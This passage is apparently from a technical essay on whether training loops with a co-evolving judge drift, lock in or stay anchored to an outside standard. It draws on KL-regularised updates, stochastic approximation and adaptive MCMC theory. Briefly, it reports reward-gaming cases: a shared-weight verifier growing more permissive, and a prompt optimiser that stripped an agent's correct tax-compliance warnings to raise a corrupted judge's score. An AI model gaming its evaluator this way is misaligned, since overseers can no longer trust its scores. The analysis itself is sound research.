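# Stability of training loops in which the judge changes along with the policy

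## The training loop and the mathematics used to study it

After pretraining a language model on a large body of text, developers usually sample its answers to prompts, score them, and adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model in training is the policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Whatever assigns the score is the judge, J, and the score is the reward, r(x, y). In the standard arrangement, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and freeze it while the policy trains. Human comparisons are expensive, and many researchers have replaced the frozen judge with one that changes during the run, often because the judge is the policy itself. The stability question is whether such a loop keeps moving, settles at a point determined by its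 starting state, or stays near some standard outside the loop.

In each round, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and an optimiser updates the policy's weights. The judge then changes too, either because someone retrains it or because its verdicts depend on the policy. This makes it a co-evolving judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "judge" for learned or prompted evaluators and uses "verifier" for evaluators with soundness guarantees, such as proof checkers. A wider definition of "judge" that includes simple rules such as majority vote is better for comparing loops, because these rules also assign rewards and change.

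### Four designs for the judge

In the best-known design, the same model writes answers and grades them, using a different prompt for each task. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write four candidate answers to a prompt, then grade each answer three times under a five-point scheme. They averaged the three grades, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and trained the model to favour the higher-scoring one. The trained model wrote and graded the answers for the next round, so the judge changed once per round.

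Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, use one parameter vector θ to define both the policy π_θ and the reward r_θ. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, point out that a policy trained against a fixed verifier can gain reward only by producing answers that the verifier already scores highly, whereas with shared weights the reward can also rise because the verifier has become more permissive. This can happen even if the gradient through the score is blocked. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, explain that blocking the gradient removes the direct path, but the policy's update still changes the verifier because the two use the same weights. They work with image generators, but their reasoning is not specific to images.

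A second design gives the judge its own copy of the policy's weights and synchronises it from time to time, so the lag between judge and policy is adjustable. Synchronising at every step is equivalent to sharing weights, and never synchronising leaves the judge frozen. Chen and Pan use both approaches in one run. Their judge follows the policy's adapter, a small set of added trainable weights, for 250 optimiser steps, and then they freeze it as a snapshot. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a baseline with a frozen judge, an unmodified copy of the base model that returns a reward of 1 for "Yes" and 0 for anything else.

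Other loops train a separate judge. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and a reward model within each training step, and its reward model reads a reference answer alongside the response, so outside information enters every score. In *J-Zero* (2026), a challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge adapts along with them so that its supervision suits the latest solver. A separate judge shares no weights with the policy, so updating the policy does not directly change the judge. The feedback loop is still closed, though less directly, if the judge's training labels derive from the policy's answers and the judge's earlier verdicts, whereas labels from people or answer keys add outside information.

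The last design has no explicit judge. In majority-vote training, the policy answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler version, in which the reward is the policy's own log-probability, r_t(y|x) = log π_t(y|x). Neither version has a judge-retraining step that a developer could postpone, so the reward changes whenever the policy does, unless the developer computes the vote or the probability from a saved copy of the policy.

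### The regularised update

Maximising reward alone would push all probability onto the top-scoring answer. Most methods therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model π_ref, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a single prompt, the training problem is to choose π so as to maximise

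Σ_y π(y) r(y) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β is the update strength: a large β makes the penalty weak. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution step by step, with a β that is the reciprocal of this one. Multiplying the objective by β leaves the maximiser where it was, and the two terms then combine into

−Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(β r(y)))].

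The expression under π(y) does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all answers, and let π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z, which is a proper distribution. The objective becomes log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and the divergence cannot fall below zero, so the best choice is π = π*. Hence

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(β r(y)).

This theorem applies to an ideal update, in which the optimiser can choose any distribution. A real network, trained with finitely many gradient steps on finitely many samples, at best approximates the result of that update.

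Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087 for B. Dividing the weights by their sum gives B a probability of 0.64, and the update has multiplied the odds of B against A by e.

The effect of further rounds depends on the reference. If it is fixed at the starting model, a second round with the same judge gives B a probability of 0.64 again. If it is rolling, so that each round measures distance from the latest policy, the odds of B grow by a factor of e every round, and its probability rises to 0.83, then 0.93, and on towards 1. A rolling reference limits how fast the policy changes but not where it ends up, which depends on the judge. The target distribution is the one the policy would eventually reach if the current judge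 were frozen. Here it is the 0.36–0.64 split if the reference is fixed and certainty on B if it rolls.

Two methods approximate this update in practice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Yuan and colleagues used, starts by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = (1/β) log [π_new(y) / π_ref(y)] + (1/β) log Z

In the difference between two answers the awkward Z cancels. DPO assumes that the chance of one answer beating another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, and then fits the policy directly to pairs of a winner y_w and a loser y_l by minimising

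−log σ( (1/β) log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − (1/β) log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

No separate reward model is needed. But when the judge's numerical scores are used only to pick the pair, the loss does not depend on the difference between them, so a pair scored five and one enters the loss in the same way as a pair scored four and three.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each the advantage A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, computed within the group. Gradient steps then raise the probability of answers with positive advantage, under a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that with pass/fail rewards, an exact KL penalty and no clipping of the probability ratios, the best policy at each iteration again has the exponential form, with the standardised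 reward in place of the raw one. If the current policy passes 20% of the time, a pass has an advantage of +2 and a fail −0.5; at 80% the values are +0.5 and −2. GRPO therefore rescales the judge's scores as the policy changes, even if the judge is frozen and the same answers keep passing. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the penalty GRPO ordinarily uses behaves, at a stationary policy, like the KL divergence with its arguments reversed. The resulting policy is not exponential, so the formula is only a working approximation for GRPO as people run it.

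### Markov chains and distance between distributions

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. Take a sampler that moves between answers A and B. From A it moves to B with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays; from B it moves to A with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays. The rule that assigns to each state a distribution over next states is the transition kernel, in this case a table of four numbers:

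| | next A | next B |
|---|---|---|
| now A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| now B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A stationary distribution is one that the kernel leaves unchanged. For this chain it is 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, because the flow from A to B (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12) equals the flow from B to A (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12).

Total variation distance measures how far the chain is from its stationary distribution. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, or sup_E |P(E) − Q(E)| in the notation that *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) and most textbooks share. A chain that starts at A for certain is at distance 0.4 from the stationary distribution. After one step its distribution is (0.8, 0.2), at distance 0.2, and after two steps it is (0.7, 0.3), at distance 0.1, so the distance halves at each step. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, two policies at distance d differ in average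 reward by at most d.

A training run is a Markov chain if its state includes everything the next update depends on, namely the policy's weights, the judge's weights and the optimiser's running averages. That state is too large for this description to be of much use. A more workable approach is to hold the judge fixed temporarily, treat the policy's updates as a transition kernel with its own long-run behaviour, and then let changes in the judge alter the kernel. Statisticians have studied a similar situation in adaptive samplers, which retune their kernel while they run. Their theorems are about samplers and apply to language-model training only by analogy.

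### Noisy updates and step sizes

Each policy update rests on a limited batch of prompts and answers, so its direction is partly noise. The classical treatment is that of Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who in 1951 gave a method for finding the point where a function h is zero when one can observe h only with random error. Their recursion is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + a_t · [h(θ_t) + noise_t],

with step sizes a_t > 0 that satisfy Σ a_t = ∞ and Σ a_t² < ∞. The infinite sum lets the process travel as far as it needs to. The finite sum of squares keeps the accumulated noise bounded, so that the process can come to rest. Steps of 1/t meet both conditions.

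Suppose a frozen judge accepts 70% of a fixed policy's answers, and θ is a running estimate of that rate which starts at 0. After each verdict X_t, either 1 or 0, the estimate moves by a_t (X_t − θ_t), so h(θ) = 0.7 − θ. With a_t = 1/t, the estimate is the average of the verdicts and converges to 0.7. With a constant step of 0.1, it approaches 0.7 and then keeps fluctuating around it, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. With steps of 1/(t+1)², whose sum is finite, the estimate never reaches 0.7. Its expected value converges to 0.35, which leaves half of the initial error.

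Many small steps average out much of the noise. If one plots θ_t against the accumulated step size a_1 + a_2 + … + a_t, the path comes to follow the differential equation dθ/ds = h(θ). In the example, the solution is 0.7 × (1 − e^(−s)), which smoothly approaches the true rate. Besides the conditions on the step sizes, the general theorem mainly requires that h is smooth enough, that the noise has zero mean and bounded variance given the past, and that θ_t stays bounded. This theory, called stochastic approximation, is useful because one can study the deterministic equation and apply the conclusions to the noisy process.

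Actual training runs stop after finitely many steps, so they can only approximate the step-size conditions. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, lower the DPO learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. Limit theorems describe where such a run is heading, but not whether it gets there before training stops.

### Why a changing judge changes the problem

With a frozen judge and a fixed reference, average reward minus the penalty is a function F of the policy that stays the same in every round. F ranks any two policies, and it never decreases along the averaged path of plain gradient training, because that path follows the gradient of F. The judge may be bad, and the optimum may be a policy that nobody wants, but the problem is well defined and has a definite solution, which the regularised update gives in closed form.

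When the judge changes along with the policy, training no longer optimises a single fixed function. F now depends on both the policy and the judge, so a small training step changes it through two terms. The policy term is the change in how well the policy does by the current standard, and the judge term is the change caused by the shift in that standard. The optimiser chooses its step to improve the policy term, but the judge term can be positive or negative, so a step that raises reward under the current judge may lower it under the updated one. A rise in measured reward is therefore no longer enough to tell whether the policy improved or the standard shifted.

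In the two-answer example, the judge can be replaced by a majority vote over many samples, with the reference still fixed at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B and β = 1. If A is the more common answer at the start, the vote rewards A and the update sets its probability to 0.80. If B is more common, the same rule sets B's probability to 0.64. In both cases the leading answer stays ahead, so further updates give the same result. The objective does not determine which outcome is reached. That depends on the starting policy, which has no effect on the optimum when the judge is frozen.

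Chen and colleagues build their survey around a similar divide. They describe improvement against a fixed external evaluator as convergent, and improvement that also modifies its own criteria, with no external anchor, as "divergent in principle". This is a definition and a warning, but it is too simple to serve as a prediction. In the vote, the judge changes with the policy and no outside standard fixes the winner, yet the loop still converges.

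## Three possible outcomes: drift, lock-in and anchoring

A loop can converge without being well behaved. The majority vote also converges, but the starting policy determines which answer wins, so it is more useful to ask what determines where a loop converges.

Let x be a measurable property of the policy, such as the log-odds of one answer against another or the average length of its answers. Let s be the value of x set by an outside standard that the loop cannot alter, such as an answer key or a fixed set of human ratings. A loop is anchored to s if the distance between x and s eventually stays below a bound D that is the same for every starting point. With noisy updates, the bound applies to the average distance. A loop locks in if x settles at a value that depends on the starting model or on noise in the early rounds. A loop drifts if x keeps moving and no outside standard limits how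 far it goes.

Rerunning the loop can distinguish lock-in from anchoring. The loop has locked in if a new starting model or random seed changes where it settles, and it is anchored if only a new standard does. A fixed reference model complicates this test because it is usually both the starting model and a standard that the loop cannot alter. Separating these two roles requires starting the policy from a different model while keeping the same reference.

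Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so any loop stays within distance 1 of any standard, and a claim of anchoring means little unless it states D. Whether a run counts as drifting can also depend on the choice of x. With a frozen judge and a rolling reference, the log-odds of answer B rose by 1 every round without limit, so the run drifts when x is the log-odds. It settles when x is the probability of B, which approached 1.

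### Convergence, improvement and stalls

Research on performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later train on, distinguishes convergence from improvement. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if retraining on the data its own deployment produces would leave it unchanged. A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) recounts that neither property implies the other. By analogy, a policy that has stopped changing may fully meet its current judge's standard and still be worse than an earlier version of itself.

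Fu and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions of their convergence theorem, the harm from a poorly conditioned starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds. They define success as the policy putting most of its probability on its own favourite answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The theorem therefore shows that the starting model's lack of confidence fades, but not that its choice of favourite does.

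Anchoring does not guarantee improvement either, because the standard may be poor. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse an idealised loop for one prompt with n possible answers. Each answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and a separate term pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution. They prove that if that term's coefficient exceeds n/(4(n−1)), which is about 0.28 for ten answers, the policy ends at the uniform distribution wherever it starts. The loop is anchored because the starting point does not affect the result, but the final policy amounts to random guessing.

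A loop can also stop improving because its reward no longer distinguishes answers. Under GRPO, if every answer in a group earns the same score, all the advantages are zero and the reward contributes no gradient. *EvoRS* (2026) describes how fixed scorers approach this state as the scores of later responses fall within a narrower range, which makes the reward worse at separating samples. *J-Zero* adapts its judge to get past the performance ceiling that a fixed judge imposes.

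A stall caused by a saturated scorer is easy to confuse with lock-in, since a vote in which all samples agree also gives equal rewards. To distinguish them, one can insert a different answer by hand. A vote gives that answer a score of 0, which pushes the policy back toward the agreed answer, whereas a saturated scorer gives it about the same score as the rest.

Published work uses these terms differently. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes self-rewarding loops that "drift to degenerate fixed points". Under the definitions above, a loop that ends at a fixed point has not drifted, and it has locked in if where it started determined which point it reached. Chen and colleagues use "frame lock-in" for a loop that keeps optimising an objective no longer worth optimising. Here, that would count as anchoring to a poor standard if the loop cannot alter the objective.

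Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use "lock-in" in a closer sense. In their loops, a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite that scores better on a small set of test items. If the loop reuses the set and an instruction scores well partly by luck, later candidates must beat its inflated score. In loops that kept any apparent improvement, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Early noise may therefore decide which instruction survives, although Hu and Tang did not isolate the effect of the inflation on later choices.

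### A linear model of policy and judge

A model with two moving numbers can produce all three outcomes. It is an illustration, not a theorem about language-model training. Let x be the policy's position on some scale and y the position that the judge currently favours:

dx/dt = a (y − x)

dy/dt = b (c·x + (1 − c)·s − y)

The policy moves towards the judge's position at speed a. The judge moves at speed b towards s + c(x − s), where x is the policy's position, s is the outside standard, and c, which is zero or positive, is the feedback gain. This target is c times as far from the standard as the policy is, so at c = 0 the judge follows the standard alone. If the policy's answers are 100 words too long and the judge comes to prefer answers that are 120 words too long, c is 1.2.

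Measuring both positions from the standard, with u = x − s and v = y − s, gives

du/dt = −a·u + a·v

dv/dt = bc·u − b·v.

The matrix of coefficients has trace −(a + b) and determinant ab − abc = ab(1 − c). A two-variable linear system returns to its resting point from every start exactly when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. Here the trace is always negative, and the determinant is positive only when c is below 1. In that case, policy and judge both return to s, and the loop is anchored. When c is above 1, the determinant is negative, one combination of u and v grows exponentially, and almost every start leads away from s without limit. The speeds a and b affect how fast this happens but not which case applies. In nonlinear loops, the judge's speed relative to the policy can also determine whether the loop settles.

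At c = 1 the standard drops out of the equations. The quantity b·x + a·y then stays constant, because

d(b·x + a·y)/dt = ab(y − x) + ab(x − y) = 0.

In lock-in, the gap between policy and judge shrinks at rate a + b, so both stop at (b·x₀ + a·y₀)/(a + b), where x₀ and y₀ are their starting positions. The slower one ends closer to where it started. If the policy starts at 0 and the judge at 1, they meet at 0.8 when the policy moves four times as fast as the judge, and at 0.2 when the judge is four times as fast. A simulation in *Asynchronous Gossip for Averaging and Spectral Ranking* (2013) shows a similar effect in a network of two nodes that repeatedly average their values. When one node updated twice as fast as the other, they agreed on 0.2306 instead of the intended 0.3750.

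*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a closely related result for predictive models that influence their own training data. If each retraining turns the current model f into αf* + βf, where f* is a signal that does not depend on the model, the sequence converges to αf*/(1 − β) from every starting model if and only if |β| < 1. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the limit is f*, just as the linear model returns to s at c = 0.9.

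A gain of 1 can produce drift or lock-in, depending on whether any outside signal remains. In Hardt's model, the outside signal keeps its strength α, so every round adds the same amount and the loop drifts without ever settling. In the linear model, the weight on the standard falls to zero, and the loop locks in.

The gain can also vary with the policy's position. In the two-answer vote, a small change near a tie switches the reward from one answer to the other, so the gain there is far above 1. Once one answer has a clear lead, small changes in the policy don't change the reward, so the gain is zero. The loop therefore leaves the tie and settles on one side. A gain above 1 shows that a loop will move away from a particular resting point, but it may still settle at another.

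Few studies have measured the gain directly. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeated supervised training on a model's own outputs mostly left its traits unchanged or weakened them. Where a trait did grow, changing the random seed generally removed the growth. In the linear model's terms, these loops had a gain of about 1 or less. But they trained the model by imitation, without a judge, so they are weak evidence about loops in which a judge influences the policy.

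### Noise when the gain is 1

Noise matters most at c = 1, where it turns lock-in into drift because nothing pulls b·x + a·y back after a random push. With constant step sizes, every round adds the same variance, so this combination follows a random walk whose standard deviation is ten times as large after 10,000 rounds as after 100.

If the steps instead shrink and satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, the gap between policy and judge still closes, but the loop settles at a random point. Kar and Moura (2007) proved this in *Distributed Consensus Algorithms in Sensor Networks With Imperfect Communication* for sensors that average noisy messages from their neighbours. The expected limit is the initial average, and the limit's variance is proportional to the sum of the squared steps if the noise variance is constant. The linear model with c = 1 and a = b is their two-sensor case.

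If the step size in round t is 1/t, the squared step sizes sum to about 1.645. The first ten rounds contribute 1.550 of that, so they account for 94% of the variance in the resting point, however long the run continues. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) contains a comparable theorem for generative models that train on their own output. In its martingale case, where the disturbances average zero given the past, the process moves only a finite distance from its starting value.

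A random walk on probabilities eventually stops at 0 or 1. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied models that learn each round by maximum likelihood from a fixed number of samples of their previous version. The expected share of each answer stays constant, but sampling noise moves the actual shares until one answer's share reaches 1, after which nothing can change. They showed that in a model with a separate parameter for every answer, an answer's chance of taking over equals its initial share. If a policy's initial samples are split 60 to 40 between A and B, it has a 60% chance of ending up always answering A. This process has no judge, so it applies to self-rewarding loops only by analogy, but it shows how noise alone can produce lock-in.

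### How feedback multiplies a judge's bias

Suppose the judge adds a constant error e on each pass, so that it moves towards c·x + (1 − c)·s + e. At rest, policy and judge are at the same point, and

x = c·x + (1 − c)·s + e, so x − s = e/(1 − c).

If the judge adds a constant bias e each round, the loop is still anchored, but further from the standard. The policy learns the bias, then the judge carries a fraction c of the policy's shift into its new baseline and adds e again. Over many rounds, the contributions e, ce, c²e and so on sum to e/(1 − c). At c = 0.9, a bias of 0.1 grows to an error of 1.0.

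The table also gives the time constant of the slowest decay when a and b both equal 1. This is how long the slowest-decaying part of a deviation from the resting point takes to shrink to 37% of its size.

| Feedback gain c | Resting error from a bias of 0.1 | Slowest time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 199.5 |

The loops that multiply bias most also take the longest to show the effect. At c = 1 the loop has no resting point, because b·x + a·y grows at the constant rate abe. So in this model, lock-in requires an unbiased judge, and any persistent bias produces drift.

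The loop multiplies only the errors that the judge adds anew on each pass. If the outside standard is wrong by e, the judge's goal is c·x + (1 − c)(s + e), and the loop rests at s + e. A fixed error in an answer key therefore shifts the resting point by exactly that error, however high the gain.

A small fault can cause a large change in behaviour even when the loop doesn't multiply the judge's error. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a prompt optimiser working with a corrupted label that made an agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses look like false alarms. The optimiser removed the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt, and the measured score went up. This can happen with a frozen judge, where c = 0 and the policy takes on the judge's error at its original size.

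The error can also change during training. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a study of self-improving robot and driving policies, found that a judge inside the loop became less reliable as the policy moved away from the data used to fit the judge. On driving data from Boston, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.164 to 0.383. If e grows with distance from the standard, that growth adds to the feedback gain, and the formula with a constant e understates the final error.

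### A lucky start and a short run

A loop can converge to the truth without being anchored to it. Suppose the correct answer is already the policy's most common one and majority-vote training makes it certain. Accuracy on that prompt reaches 100%, but by the definitions above the loop has locked in, because training would have made a wrong answer certain in the same way if that had been the most common. In their idealised loop, Hwang and Hwang proved that when the pull towards uniformity has a coefficient below 1/n, the initially most likely answer ends in the lead from almost every starting point. They also showed that exploration terms which treat all answers alike preserve the order of the answers' probabilities, and so cannot correct a wrong majority.

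Average accuracy can hide lock-in. Hwang and Hwang trained a model by majority vote on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that its initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Single-sample accuracy rose from 0.354 to 0.481, but the accuracy of the majority answer did not rise. The improvement came from the model more often giving answers it already favoured. Lock-in and anchoring to the truth would lead to different results on prompts where the starting majority is wrong, so those prompts can distinguish the two.

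A short run can also make an unstable loop look stable. In the linear model with a = b = 1, let the policy and judge both start one unit from the standard. After two units of time, the policy's distance is 0.93 if c = 0.9 and 1.08 if c = 1.1, so with some measurement noise both loops look stable. After 50 units, the distance is 0.08 if c = 0.9 and 11 if c = 1.1.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports a run with this uncertainty. After six iterations, the pass rate on the training tasks was at its highest, 0.696, but accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems, was below the starting model's. The KL divergence rose from 0.082 to 0.096 in the last iteration, so the policy had not settled. However, the experiment used one random seed, and the differences in HumanEval accuracy were three to seven problems. The run is compatible with both drift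 and slow convergence to a resting point somewhat worse than the start.

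## Diminishing adaptation and containment in adaptive Markov chain samplers

An adaptive sampler resembles a training loop with a changing judge. The sampler's state corresponds to the policy, and its tuning parameter corresponds to the judge. The sampler is simpler because its kernel changes while its target distribution stays fixed, whereas a new judge usually changes the target as well.

### Why samplers tune themselves

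Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples from a distribution μ that can be evaluated up to a constant factor but cannot be drawn from directly. It runs a Markov chain whose stationary distribution is μ and treats the chain's later states as approximate draws. In the random-walk Metropolis algorithm, a chain at x proposes a nearby point y, moves there with probability min(1, μ(y)/μ(x)), and otherwise stays at x.

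Any symmetric proposal leaves μ stationary, but the choice greatly affects speed. Short steps explore slowly, and the chain rejects most long steps because they land in improbable regions. Green, Łatuszyński and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian computation*, recount a result that in high dimensions the best scale makes the chain accept about 23% of its proposals. The best shape follows the target's covariance, which is unknown before sampling starts.

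Haario, Saksman and Tamminen (2001), in *An adaptive Metropolis algorithm*, let the chain learn this covariance as it goes. After an initial period, the proposal at step t is a Gaussian centred on the current point with covariance

C_t = s_d · cov(X_0, …, X_{t−1}) + s_d · ε · I,

where d is the dimension, s_d = 2.4²/d, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant that keeps the proposal from going flat in some direction. A new state changes the covariance of t earlier ones by an amount of order 1/t, so the tuning slows down by itself. Andrieu and Moulines (2006), in *On the Ergodicity Properties of Some Adaptive MCMC Algorithms*, write the procedure as a stochastic approximation, with the same form as the Robbins–Monro recursion.

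Haario and colleagues proved that if the target has a bounded density on a bounded region, the chain's running average of any bounded function converges to the true mean. In eight-dimensional tests, their sampler was as accurate on Gaussian targets as a Metropolis algorithm with a near-optimal proposal from the start, and more accurate on two curved targets. In simulations in Roberts and Rosenthal's *Examples of Adaptive MCMC* (2006), adaptive samplers also performed better than non-adaptive ones, even in high dimension.

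An earlier version of the algorithm computed the covariance from a fixed number of recent states, so its tuning never slowed. Haario and colleagues tested it with a window of 200 states on a target distribution shaped like a long, flat rectangle crossed by a tall, thin strip, with about half the probability in the strip. The proposal kept turning to match whichever shape the chain had recently visited, and the simulated distribution on the strip was off by about 10%. The version that used the whole history showed no such bias.

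### How correct kernels can give a wrong answer

A two-state chain is enough to reproduce the fault. Suppose the target is (1/2, 1/2). A kernel that flips the state with probability θ from either state leaves this target unchanged for every θ. Suppose θ is 0.9 whenever the chain is in state 1 and 0.1 whenever it is in state 2. Each kernel preserves the target on its own, but the combined process leaves state 1 nine times as readily as state 2. The flows balance when 0.9·p₁ = 0.1·p₂, which gives (0.1, 0.9). From either state, the next state is 2 with probability 0.9, so the process reaches this wrong distribution after one step and stays there however long it runs.

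Andrieu and Moulines give θ(2)/(θ(1) + θ(2)) as the general formula for the long-run probability of state 1, where θ(1) and θ(2) are the probabilities of flipping out of states 1 and 2. This probability equals 1/2 only if θ(1) = θ(2).

The error arises because the parameter depends on the current state. If a fair coin chose between 0.9 and 0.1 at each step, the chain would leave either state with probability 0.5 and the target would remain stationary. Roberts and Rosenthal (2007), in *Coupling and Ergodicity of Adaptive MCMC*, prove that choosing the parameter independently of the state always keeps the target stationary, but the chain may still fail to converge to it. In one of their examples, two kernels on four states alternate on a fixed schedule. A chain using either kernel alone would converge, but with both, a chain that starts in state 1 moves between states 1 and 2 forever and never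 visits the other two, which hold 3/7 of the target's probability.

Their main counterexample uses a tuning rule that looks sensible. A Metropolis sampler on the states 1 to 4 proposes a move to any integer within distance γ of the current one. After an accepted proposal it sets γ = 2, since there may be room for longer steps, and after a rejection it sets γ = 1. The target distribution gives state 1 a small probability a, state 2 the much smaller probability a³, and states 3 and 4 equal shares of the rest.

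Suppose the chain is in state 1 with γ = 1. The only proposal inside the state space is state 2, which the chain accepts with probability a³/a = a². Half the proposals fall outside the space, so the chance of leaving state 1 is a²/2 per step. A step of length 2 would take the chain past state 2 to state 3, but each rejection keeps γ at 1. From any state, the chance of entering this trap within three steps is of order a, far larger than the chance of leaving it. As a shrinks, the distance between the chain's long-run distribution and the target approaches 1, the largest possible value. For a = 0.01, the calculated long-run probability of state 1 is about 95%, compared with 1% under the target.

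Roberts and Rosenthal prove that, under the same rule, the chain converges to the target distribution if the sampler adjusts γ at step n only with probability p(n), and p(n) tends to zero.

### The Roberts–Rosenthal theorem

That result follows from a general theorem. Let P_γ be the kernel with parameter γ, and suppose every P_γ has the same stationary distribution μ and converges to it when γ is fixed. Let X_n and γ_n be the state and parameter at step n, and let ‖·‖ denote total variation distance. The theorem has two conditions.

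**Diminishing adaptation.** The largest change in the kernel between consecutive steps,

D_n = sup_x ‖P_{γ_{n+1}}(x, ·) − P_{γ_n}(x, ·)‖,

tends to zero in probability. That is, the chance that D_n exceeds any given threshold goes to zero.

**Containment.** Define the convergence time of a frozen kernel as

M_ε(x, γ) = min{ n ≥ 1 : ‖P_γⁿ(x, ·) − μ‖ ≤ ε }.

M_ε(x, γ) is the number of steps a chain started at x would need to come within ε of the target if γ stayed fixed. Containment holds if, for every ε > 0, the sequence M_ε(X_n, γ_n) is bounded in probability, meaning that for every δ > 0 there is a single number N such that P(M_ε(X_n, γ_n) ≤ N) ≥ 1 − δ at every step n.

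If both conditions hold for a given starting point, Roberts and Rosenthal prove, the distribution of X_n converges to μ in total variation.

The parameter γ need not converge. The changes D_n may add up to infinity, as changes of size 1/n do, so γ can keep moving forever as long as it moves more and more slowly. A sampler can satisfy diminishing adaptation by making smaller and smaller changes or by making changes less and less often.

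The chain with flip probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 satisfies containment, since either kernel, if held fixed, comes within 0.01 of the target in 18 steps. It violates diminishing adaptation because the kernel changes by 0.8 each time the state changes, which in the long run happens in 18% of steps.

The theorem describes the distribution of the state at a late step across many possible runs, but the history of a single run can look different. Roberts and Rosenthal divide time into blocks, each eventually much longer than all the earlier ones together. In block k, the sampler follows a harmful tuning rule throughout with probability 1/k, and otherwise keeps its kernel fixed. The chance of harmful tuning at any given step approaches zero, so both conditions hold. But the probabilities 1/k have an infinite sum, so harmful blocks keep recurring, and at the end of each one the average over the run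 so far is close to a wrong value. A developer usually has only one training run to look at, so this is a reason for caution even where the analogy with samplers is good.

### Freezing the kernel to prove convergence

The proof compares the adaptive chain with one whose kernel stops changing shortly before the step of interest. It relies on the standard coupling fact that one can draw jointly from two distributions at total variation distance d so that the draws agree with probability 1 − d.

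For any small ε, containment guarantees a number N such that, at any step, the current kernel would bring the chain within ε of the target in N further steps, except with probability ε. Diminishing adaptation guarantees that, late enough in the run, each D_n is below ε/N², except with probability ε/N. The probability that any D_n in a window of N steps fails to meet this bound is therefore at most ε.

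For a step K late in the run, a second chain starts at step K − N from the adaptive chain's state and keeps the kernel from that step fixed for the next N steps. After k of those steps, the adaptive kernel has moved by at most k·ε/N², which is at most ε/N. While the two chains are in the same state, their next states can therefore be made to agree with probability at least 1 − ε/N. The chance that they separate within the N steps is then at most ε.

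The second chain has a fixed kernel, so by ordinary Markov chain theory it is within ε of the target after N steps. Adding the four possible sources of error gives a distance of at most 4ε between the adaptive chain and μ at step K. Since ε was arbitrary, the distance tends to zero.

For the two-state kernels, if θ always stays between 0.1 and 0.9, N = 18 is enough for ε = 0.01. Once θ changes by less than 0.01/18², or about 0.00003, per step, the argument guarantees a distance below 0.02. This bound is conservative, and much faster changes may be harmless.

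Containment gives a window length N that does not depend on how late in the run K is, so one can fix N first and then wait until the changes are small compared with 1/N². If convergence times grew during the run, N would have to grow too, and changes that fade slowly might never become small enough.

### What happens when containment fails

*The Containment Condition and AdapFail algorithms* (Łatuszyński and Rosenthal, 2013) illustrates this with the same two states. At step n, the chain flips with probability 1/n, whatever its state. The kernels change less and less, so diminishing adaptation holds, but the chain also flips less and less often. If the kernel were frozen at step 100, the chain would need 194 steps to come within 0.01 of the target. If it were frozen at step 10,000, the chain would need about 19,600. These times grow without bound, so containment fails.

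The chain still reaches (1/2, 1/2), because the flip probabilities have an infinite sum. How slowly it forgets its current state is easy to calculate. A step with flip probability θ multiplies the distance from the target by |1 − 2θ|. If the state at step n is known, the distance at a later step m is therefore

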